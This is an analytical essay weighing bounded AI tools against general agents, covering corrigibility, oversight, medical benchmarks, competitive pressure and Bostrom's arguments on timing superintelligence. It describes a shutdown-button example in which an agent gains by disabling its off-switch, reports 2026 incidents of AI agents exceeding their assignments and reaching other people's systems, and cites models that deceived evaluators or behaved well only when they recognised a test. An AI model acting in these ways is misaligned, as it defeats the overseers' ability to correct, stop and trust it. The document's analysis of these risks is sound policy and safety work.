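Researchers at a drug-discovery company and their colleagues warned about their own field in *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022). They reported that software for designing medicines could also propose large numbers of highly toxic molecules, including known chemical weapons. They generated the molecules only on a computer and made none of them. Making one would still have required materials, equipment and skill.

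The control argument would give little reason to restrict this software, which had no goals of its own and did nothing beyond producing designs. The danger came from the people who might use it. Aguirre recognises this problem and says an expert virology system should probably face stricter rules even if it is narrow and passive.

Narrow programs of this kind still need a dangerous-capability threshold, but their dangers are usually easier to anticipate than a general model's. For a molecule-design program, the obvious concern is toxicity, and the developer can restrict access to the program or its results.

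### Whether alignment and oversight could make general systems safe

The leading developers don't accept that control requires bounded systems. They hope to align general systems with human values and to supervise them well enough to catch mistakes. If they succeed, much of the control argument no longer applies.

One goal of this research is corrigibility, which means that an agent accepts correction. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) restates five conditions for it. The agent shuts down when people ask, doesn't stop them from pressing the shutdown button, and has no incentive to press the button itself. Any agents it builds obey the same rules. The original agent otherwise pursues its normal goal.

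These conditions are harder to combine than they look. Suppose an agent gets 10 points for finishing a task and none if someone presses its shutdown button first, and the chance of that is 20 per cent. Its expected score is 8 points if it leaves the button alone and 10 if it disables the button, so it has an incentive to disable it. The designers could award 12 points for being shut down, but then the agent would do better to press the button itself. Awarding exactly 10 points removes both incentives but gives the agent no reason to keep the button working, so a well-chosen reward for shutdown is not enough.

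Some developers hope to use each generation of AI to help align the next. Aguirre compares this to a fern that persuades a small child to look after it. The child writes instructions for a slightly older child, and so on up to the head of General Motors, by which time nobody is likely to care about the fern. The analogy is a little unfair because the children never check each other's work. An older AI system might be able to check work that it could not have done itself, just as it is often easier to check a proof than to find one. It is still unclear whether this holds for long plans with subtle effects.

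*Control Inversion* accepts that developers might build a controlled superintelligence slowly from formally verified parts, though it says this would require a near-complete reversal of current priorities. Its disagreement with the developers is therefore partly about timing, since Aguirre wants evidence of control before anyone builds the system, while the companies mostly expect to improve their methods as they go. The companies did exercise some real oversight in 2026. OpenAI paused training after its incidents and shelved a model that had failed its tests, and both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed what had gone wrong. But in several cases this oversight came after their agents had reached other people's systems.

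A developer who thinks alignment is working could test this in simulations like the AI Security Institute's. If it is working, agents should exceed their assignments less often as models become more capable, but the rate rose from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra. Even a low rate would need careful interpretation, because an agent might behave well only because it had recognised the test. Aguirre cites tests in which models deliberately deceived their evaluators. The scan software doesn't raise this problem, because it can only flag scans, whether or not it is being tested.

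## Whether bounded systems can deliver enough and withstand competition

Bounded systems could be easier to control than general ones and still be a poor basis for policy. They might not produce the benefits that people expect from AGI, such as much faster medical research. Or they might produce most of those benefits, but companies and governments might still choose general agents because they gain more from them.

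### What specialised systems have achieved

Supporters of bounded AI can point to the success of AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein structures. In a 2020 contest to predict structures that laboratories had worked out but not yet published, its median score was 92.4 out of 100. Scientists regard a score of about 90 as comparable to a laboratory measurement. Google DeepMind and its partners have since published more than 200 million predicted structures, which biologists can look up instead of spending months on an experiment. But a structure is only one step towards a drug, which still requires years of chemistry and clinical trials.

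The other success is weather forecasting. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which supplies forecasts to national weather services, put a machine-learning model into daily operation in February 2025. The centre reported that the model beat physics-based forecasts by up to 20 per cent on some measures and used about a thousandth of the energy. It still runs its physics-based system, partly because the new model has a coarser grid and takes its starting conditions from the older system.

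Aguirre argues in Keep the Future Human that tools like these could provide almost everything people want from AI. He says physics and medicine already have plenty of brilliant people and need better tools more than they need large numbers of artificial geniuses. AlphaFold and the weather model are evidence for this in fields that have good data and a clear measure of success. AlphaFold was trained on more than 100,000 protein structures that scientists had measured over five decades, and the weather model on about 40 years of reconstructed weather. Few fields have comparable data. For example, nobody has records of that quality on why an antidepressant helps one patient and not another.

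### What general systems did in 2026

General systems have started to produce research too, but outsiders have checked much less of it. On 6 October OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, which it described in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. TNW reported that one manuscript contains a claimed proof of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem, for one class of geometric objects, but that this proof did not follow the standard procedure. OpenAI accepts that the results without a Lean proof could contain errors. Even when a result has a Lean proof, mathematicians must confirm that the formal statement matches the manuscript's theorem and decide whether the theorem is interesting.

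The dispute over Anthropic's enzyme discovery is about credit. Reuters reported in September that, according to Anthropic, Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. A research group in Copenhagen then told the New York Times that it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. The discovery could be real even if Claude contributed little to it. To settle the dispute, Anthropic and the group would need to publish dated records of what the scientists entered and what Claude produced in response.

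Mathematics also shows how quickly a general system can overtake a specialised one. In 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, both built for mathematics, solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a silver medal. A year later a version of Google's general model Gemini solved five of six, enough for gold. This wasn't a controlled comparison, because the problems were different and the field had advanced in the intervening year. Still, it suggests that a specialised system won't always be better at its own job than a general one.

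### Head-to-head comparisons in medicine

Medicine offers more direct comparisons, though their results conflict. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenEvidence, a chat-based AI tool for clinicians, with the general models GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The systems answered 620 questions that doctors had put to OpenEvidence. The judges were 149 practising American doctors, who saw pairs of answers in their own specialty without knowing which systems had written them.

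OpenEvidence came first on accuracy, clinical usefulness, quality of sources, ease of checking and completeness. On accuracy, the share of comparisons it won was about 25 percentage points higher than the share it lost. Against GPT-5.5, for example, the doctors preferred OpenEvidence in 45 per cent of comparisons and GPT-5.5 in about 15 per cent, and considered the two equally accurate in the other 40 per cent.

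However, OpenEvidence supplied the questions and emailed the surveys, and its developers had tuned the product for the people who ask such questions. OpenEvidence's lead on accuracy fell to 14 points on questions from HealthBench, a test developed by OpenAI, and was smaller among doctors without an OpenEvidence account. The median response took about two minutes, which leaves little time to look up a source. The study measured doctors' opinions of the answers, so it can't show whether patients would do better.

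*Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) cites an evaluation with the opposite result, in which three general models beat two specialised clinical tools on medical knowledge, agreement with clinicians and real questions from clinicians. This result is also disputed. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) lists a reply objecting that limited benchmarks restrict what can be concluded.

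Neither result shows whether medicine can do without general models. OpenEvidence writes free-text answers about all of medicine, so it is far less narrow than AlphaFold. Doctorina, the product tested in *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models*, is a set of specialised components built around language models. These comparisons test how much a company can improve a language model's answers by engineering a product for one profession. Feng and colleagues draw much the same conclusion from their results.

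Comparisons between the models themselves are less favourable to specialisation. In *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support*, most medical models did no better than several general ones. The exception was Google's MedGemma-27B, which often came second. The researchers warn against concluding that medical training doesn't work, because the general models were often newer and larger. They also suggest that training on a narrow set of medical texts can make a model lose some of its general reasoning ability.

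### Which tasks need breadth

The results are easier to understand when separated by task. In *PsychiatryBench*, MedGemma averaged 78.5 per cent, close to the 80.2 per cent of the much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. MedGemma beat nearly all the general models at assigning cases to specific disorders. But it scored only 81.7 per cent on plans for managing a patient's care and 87.7 per cent on linked series of questions, compared with about 96 per cent for the leading general models. Choosing a diagnosis from a list requires precise knowledge of one field. A management plan must also account for the patient's job, family and other illnesses, and for what the patient will agree to.

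Some useful work needs even less breadth than diagnosis. *Mapping Clinical Intent in Internet Hospitals* describes a system that sorts patients' online requests, for instance by identifying those for repeat prescriptions. In that study, a model with 0.1 billion weights, fine-tuned on the hospital's records, did better than a general model with 7 billion and a specialised medical model. The researchers acknowledge that the comparison was uneven because the larger models had no training on the hospital's data. For a hospital that has the data, though, the small model is cheaper and can be tested like the scan software.

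A bounded system is most likely to be enough when the inputs and outputs have a fixed form, there are many past examples, and someone can check the answers. A more general system helps when the task changes from one case to the next, or when part of the job is to work out what the task is, as in planning a research programme.

Cost matters as well as performance. Suppose a specialised tool costs $500,000 to build and test, and saves $10 per use. It pays for itself after 50,000 uses, so a hospital might buy one to sort referrals but not to draft an unusual letter that its staff write 200 times a year. A general model can draft that letter at almost no extra cost. Much office work consists of thousands of rare tasks like this, and bounded systems will handle them only if they become very cheap to build. Drexler hoped automated development services would make them so.

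### Gwern's argument that tools become agents

Even if bounded tools could do everything people need, they might not last, according to the pseudonymous writer Gwern. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern argues that agents will replace them because agents earn more and are more intelligent.

The economic argument starts from Amdahl's law, under which speeding up one step of a process helps less and less as the other steps come to take up most of the time. Suppose an AI system takes nine minutes to assess an insurance claim and a person takes one minute to approve it. If the AI becomes 100 times faster, the whole process takes about 65 seconds, 60 of which are the person's. The company can therefore gain more by removing the person as the AI improves.

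People may also start to make the results worse. Gwern's example is advanced chess, in which a person and a program play as a team. At first the person chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders, but later the person mainly picked from the program's suggestions. By around 2007, he says, teams increasingly won because their human opponents made mistakes, sometimes by clicking on the wrong square. Most customers also want a result rather than advice about how to get one, as when someone using a route planner would prefer simply to arrive, which is often the case.

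The second, less familiar part of the argument is that an agent can do anything a tool can, since it can always answer and take no further action. With enough training to learn when acting helps, the best agent should therefore be at least as good as the best tool. Gwern thinks it will usually be better, because a system that chooses its own actions can learn more efficiently.

Suppose a laboratory wants to find the temperature, between 0 and 100 degrees, at which an enzyme stops working, to within about a tenth of a degree. If it tests temperatures at random, it will need roughly 1,000 tests. If it always tests halfway between the highest temperature that worked and the lowest that failed, it needs only ten, because each test halves the remaining range and 2^10 is 1,024. A system that can choose its next experiment has the same advantage over one that has to learn from whatever data people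 give it.

Gwern finds similar choices at every level of machine learning. Networks can choose which parts of an input to concentrate on, how long to work on a hard question, which examples to train on and even how to design other networks. AlphaGo first learned to predict human players' moves, which made it about as good as a professional. It became superhuman by playing against itself, which let it try moves no person had played and learn from the results.

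AlphaGo learned by choosing its own moves over millions of games, which shows why learning by action can help, but it never acquired any way to act outside Go. Gwern uses "agent" for everything from a network that picks its training photographs to an armed drone. The efficiency argument is convincing for letting a system choose what it learns from, and a developer can allow that in training and still sell a product that only gives advice. But the argument doesn't show that the finished product needs access to email, money or weapons.

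Another objection to the claim that an agent can always imitate a tool is that an agent that merely chooses not to send money offers weaker assurance than a system that is unable to send it. A buyer might pay for the stronger assurance, just as shops fit safes with time locks so that staff can't open them even if threatened by a robber.

### Demand for agents and the power of law

Market evidence from 2026 supports the economic part of the argument more than the rest. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that laboratories are trying to make their AI more agentic because users want this and it makes business sense. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40 per cent of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier.

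The effect on profits is less clear. In the same survey, the share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 per cent. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found, in research MIT Sloan reported on in September, that AI had raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent. Amdahl's law predicts this when people still have to decide what to build, review the code and release it. The gap gives companies a reason to automate those steps too, but it also means that a firm without agents isn't yet at a hopeless disadvantage.

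Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of disaster may slow or stop the adoption of agents, but says the pressure to adopt them will always be there. The law has restricted many profitable things for decades despite similar pressure. Chemical companies profited from refrigerants that damaged the ozone layer, but governments phased out nearly all of them under the 1987 Montreal Protocol. Many countries forbid doctors to implant genetically edited embryos, and China imprisoned the scientist He Jiankui after he did so. Autopilots can fly an airliner for most of a journey, but regulators still require two pilots on the flight deck of large passenger aircraft.

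These precedents show that restrictions can survive commercial pressure, though each was easier to achieve than restricting general AI would be. The chemical companies had substitutes to sell. Edited embryos offer a country no obvious military advantage, and airlines need permission to land wherever they fly. The pilot case is probably the most useful for someone drafting a law, because the machine could often do the job alone. A law could require human approval for particular actions, such as large payments or changes to a power grid, without keeping AI agents out of the whole economy.

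### The problem of holding back alone

A company that restricts its own systems while its rivals don't may lose customers without making anyone much safer. Suppose two companies each earn $10 billion a year from bounded tools. If one launches a general agent, it takes $4 billion of business from the other, but every agent on the market also costs each company $1 billion in expected damage.

| | Rival keeps to tools | Rival launches an agent |
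|---|---|---|
| Company keeps to tools | $10 billion | $5 billion |
| Company launches an agent | $13 billion | $8 billion |

The figures are the first company's annual earnings minus damage. It earns $3 billion more by launching an agent, whatever its rival does, and the rival is in the same position. Both therefore launch agents and earn $8 billion each, although each would have earned $10 billion if both had kept to tools.

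A company that goes slowly may also delay its technology by less than it expects. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models a laboratory that changes the share of its resources it puts into research on more capable systems:

e^(γT) = 1 + (x₀/x)^ε × (e^(γT₀) − 1)

Here T₀ is the time to reach a given level of capability with the original research share x₀, and T is the time with a new share x. The exponent ε is how strongly progress responds to resources, and γ is how fast growing computing power speeds up research. In the model's main example, a laboratory that cuts its share from 50 to 25 per cent takes 22.1 months instead of 18, well short of the 36 months it would take if halving the effort doubled the time. It does the later and harder work when it has more computing power, which makes up for much of the lost effort. If the model is roughly right, a company that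 modestly slows its research loses little time, but safety researchers also gain little time to use.

Liability could change the companies' incentives. In the two-company example, launching an agent is worth $3 billion to each, so an expected legal bill of more than $3 billion would make both prefer tools. Aguirre's proposal for strict liability would work this way if courts could enforce it. It would do little to deter a rival in a country with weaker laws, or a start-up with no assets that was willing to risk bankruptcy.

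Governments could also monitor computing power. Training the largest models takes thousands of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make. Aguirre wants the American government to build on its existing export controls by developing security mechanisms on the chips. Monitoring could reveal an unauthorised training run, but not whether it was for a weather model or a general agent, so inspectors would also need access to the developer. Monitoring is also a poor way to limit autonomy, because turning a finished model into an agent takes hardly any further training.

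Restraint by one country raises the same problem as restraint by one company. Sanders accepts that avoiding the most dangerous AI would ultimately require cooperation with China. In the Los Angeles Times, he compared the task to Ronald Reagan's nuclear negotiations with Mikhail Gorbachev. Under their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the two countries destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles with inspectors present. Inspectors can count missiles, but a model's weights can be copied onto a few disks, so an agreement on AI would probably have to rely on counting chips and inspecting data centres. Axios reported that the September summit between Trump and Xi produced a dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, which fall far short of an agreed limit.

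Countries could keep bounded systems while they negotiated. Aguirre suggests that the United States replace the race to AGI with an Apollo-style programme in which the government would pay for secure software, mathematical proofs that off-switches work, and AI for scientific research. Such a programme would make a country safer even if its rivals refused to cooperate, because secure software is harder for anyone to attack. But it would not help if a rival's general system turned out to be decisive in war. A government that thought this likely would find it very hard to stop racing to AGI without a treaty it could verify.

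### The cost of forgone benefits

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, criticized the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act after Sanders and Casar announced it. Its president, Daniel Castro, argued in a statement that more capable AI could speed up medicine and science and lower costs for families (ITIF, 2026). He said the benefits are already tangible, while many of the worst risks remain speculative. He added that China would not stop, so a ban would give it a strategic advantage without removing the danger.

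Castro is right about China if the ban comes without an agreement. His comparison of benefits and risks is less fair. The tangible benefits come from existing systems, but the bill mainly targets systems that don't exist yet, and their benefits are as speculative as their dangers. When he calls the bill a sweeping ban on future advances, he also overlooks bounded systems, most of which use too little compute for the pause to affect them. He has a stronger case on large general models, because the pause would delay successors to the ones doctors and scientists now use.

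Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, makes a much more detailed case about the harm of delay. He notes that about 170,000 people die every day, and compares developing superintelligence to having a risky operation for an otherwise fatal disease. He takes a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist.

His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. The average person has about 40 years left to live. Bostrom assumes that a successful superintelligence would cure ageing and keep everyone's annual risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 per cent. This gives a life expectancy of roughly 1,400 years. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when:

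(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, so x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97 per cent

The 97 per cent figure depends mostly on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the same calculation would give 1 − 40/60, or about 33 per cent. Neither figure implies that people should accept such a risk when they could wait and reduce it.

In his later models, Bostrom therefore considers how long to wait before a launch. Suppose a launch today has a 20 per cent chance of killing everyone, a year of safety work would reduce this to 15 per cent, and each person has a 2.5 per cent chance of dying from other causes during that year. Someone alive now would have an 80 per cent chance of surviving if the launch is immediate and about an 83 per cent chance (0.975 × 0.85) if it is delayed by a year, so waiting is better. If a second year of work would reduce the risk only from 15 to 14 per cent, waiting again would lower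 the chance of survival from 85 to about 84 per cent, so launching would be better. Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest just after developers have a complete system to study. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to develop AGI quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before deploying it fully.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) applies a similar test to a company's pauses. In its basic case, another month of pausing is worthwhile if that month's safety work will remove more risk from later development than keeping the current system adds. A company that pauses also has more computing power when it resumes, so it may then move faster than it would have without the pause. Bostrom shares this concern and also warns that a pause could push research into secret or military programmes or harden into a permanent ban.

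Bostrom says that effective anti-ageing treatments, which could come from specialised AI, might justify waiting considerably longer for superintelligence. If people became confident that age-related decline would fall by 90 per cent within five years, they could wait 50 years and face less risk of death than they would in ten years at today's rates. He doubts that near-AGI systems would reduce deaths quickly, because new treatments need clinical trials and time to reach patients. But the same delays would apply to treatments that a superintelligence invented, unless it could also make trials much faster. His models assume that mortality falls as soon as the launch succeeds, which exaggerates the harm of waiting.

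In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom's calculation ignores the interests of future generations, which he cares about. He expects that the average person, asked what risk of dying in an AI catastrophe would be worth taking for a life of 1,000 years, would find the question absurd and not name even 1 per cent. He also thinks nobody should launch superintelligence without the informed consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population, a subject Bostrom doesn't mention. Bostrom can fairly reply that he never presented the calculation as complete. He says in a preface to the online version that he set aside the analysis from the perspective of reducing existential risk, and that other important factors would affect the best timing.

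Some people reject the appeal to future generations. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* argues that nobody would accept terrible harm over the coming decades for benefits calculated over a billion years, because nobody can predict effects that far ahead. This is a good objection to precise estimates of the value of the distant future, but a weaker reply to Häggström, because we can know that extinction would leave no grandchildren without forecasting the next billion years.

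Aguirre admits that his approach would delay cures for many diseases, and calls this a real drawback. He also says that if people wait until superintelligence is safe, almost everyone will still get the rewards. That is true only if the wait is short. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 620 million people would die in ten years, equal to roughly one in 13 people now alive. Superintelligence could not have saved all of them, but any decision to wait should take their deaths into account.

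A reply in the online discussion of *The costs of caution* suggests that if the danger comes from systems like large language models, and progress in medicine and robotics comes from other kinds of AI, governments can slow the development of those systems without slowing that progress. AlphaFold is one of these other kinds of AI, but OpenEvidence and much of the software that scientists now use to read papers and write code are not. A legislature that restricts general systems should therefore also pay for bounded medical ones, especially the data and clinical trials that companies are unlikely to fund. It should also set a date to review the restriction, so that a pause meant to last a few years doesn't become permanent by neglect.
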